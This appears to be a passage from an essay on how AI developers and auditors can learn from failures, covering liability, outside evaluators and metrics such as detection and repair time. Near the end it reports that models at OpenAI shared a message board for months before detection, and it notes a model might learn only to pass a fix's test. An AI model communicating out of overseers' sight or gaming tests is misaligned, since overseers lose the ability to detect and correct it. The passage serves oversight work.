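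Fear of lawsuits discourages reporting, so reporting rules can conflict with legal liability. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. AI companies could stay liable for accidents and still let employees report near misses in confidence, as pilots can in American aviation.

Outside investigators can find what a company overlooks or would prefer not to publish. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants every leading developer to give evaluators like METR permanent access similar to an employee's, and cites the government supervisors who work inside some banks. He says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence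 recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The main risk is that a company may choose and pay an evaluator who is easy to please, as happened with the rating agencies before 2008.

### Measuring whether learning keeps pace

Auditors could publish a few figures for each type of failure:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection time | From the first occurrence until somebody notices |
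| Repair time | From then until an independent test confirms a fix |
| Spread time | From then until other developers have checked their own models |
| Recurrence | How often the next model fails in the same way, per million hours of work |

The first three add up to the learning lag, which auditors could compare with the time a generation of models stays in use.

Companies could make these figures look better than they are. A company that fixes nine faults in a week and never fixes the tenth could report a median repair time of one week, so auditors should also publish the age of every fault still open. Tests of a fix should use situations the developer didn't train the model on, since otherwise the model may have learned only to pass the test.

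It takes many hours of use to measure whether a failure recurs. Suppose a model misbehaved in a certain way ten times in a million hours, and its successor has run for 100,000 hours without doing so. Even if the developer had fixed nothing, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that time. Over 300,000 hours the chance would be 5 per cent. A simple count of incidents is less useful, because it rises when more people use AI or when monitoring improves.

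At OpenAI, detection seems to have been the slowest step. Models shared the message board for months, while the training pause that followed lasted two weeks. New versions can follow within weeks, so a fault hidden for months could pass through several of them before anyone began to fix it.
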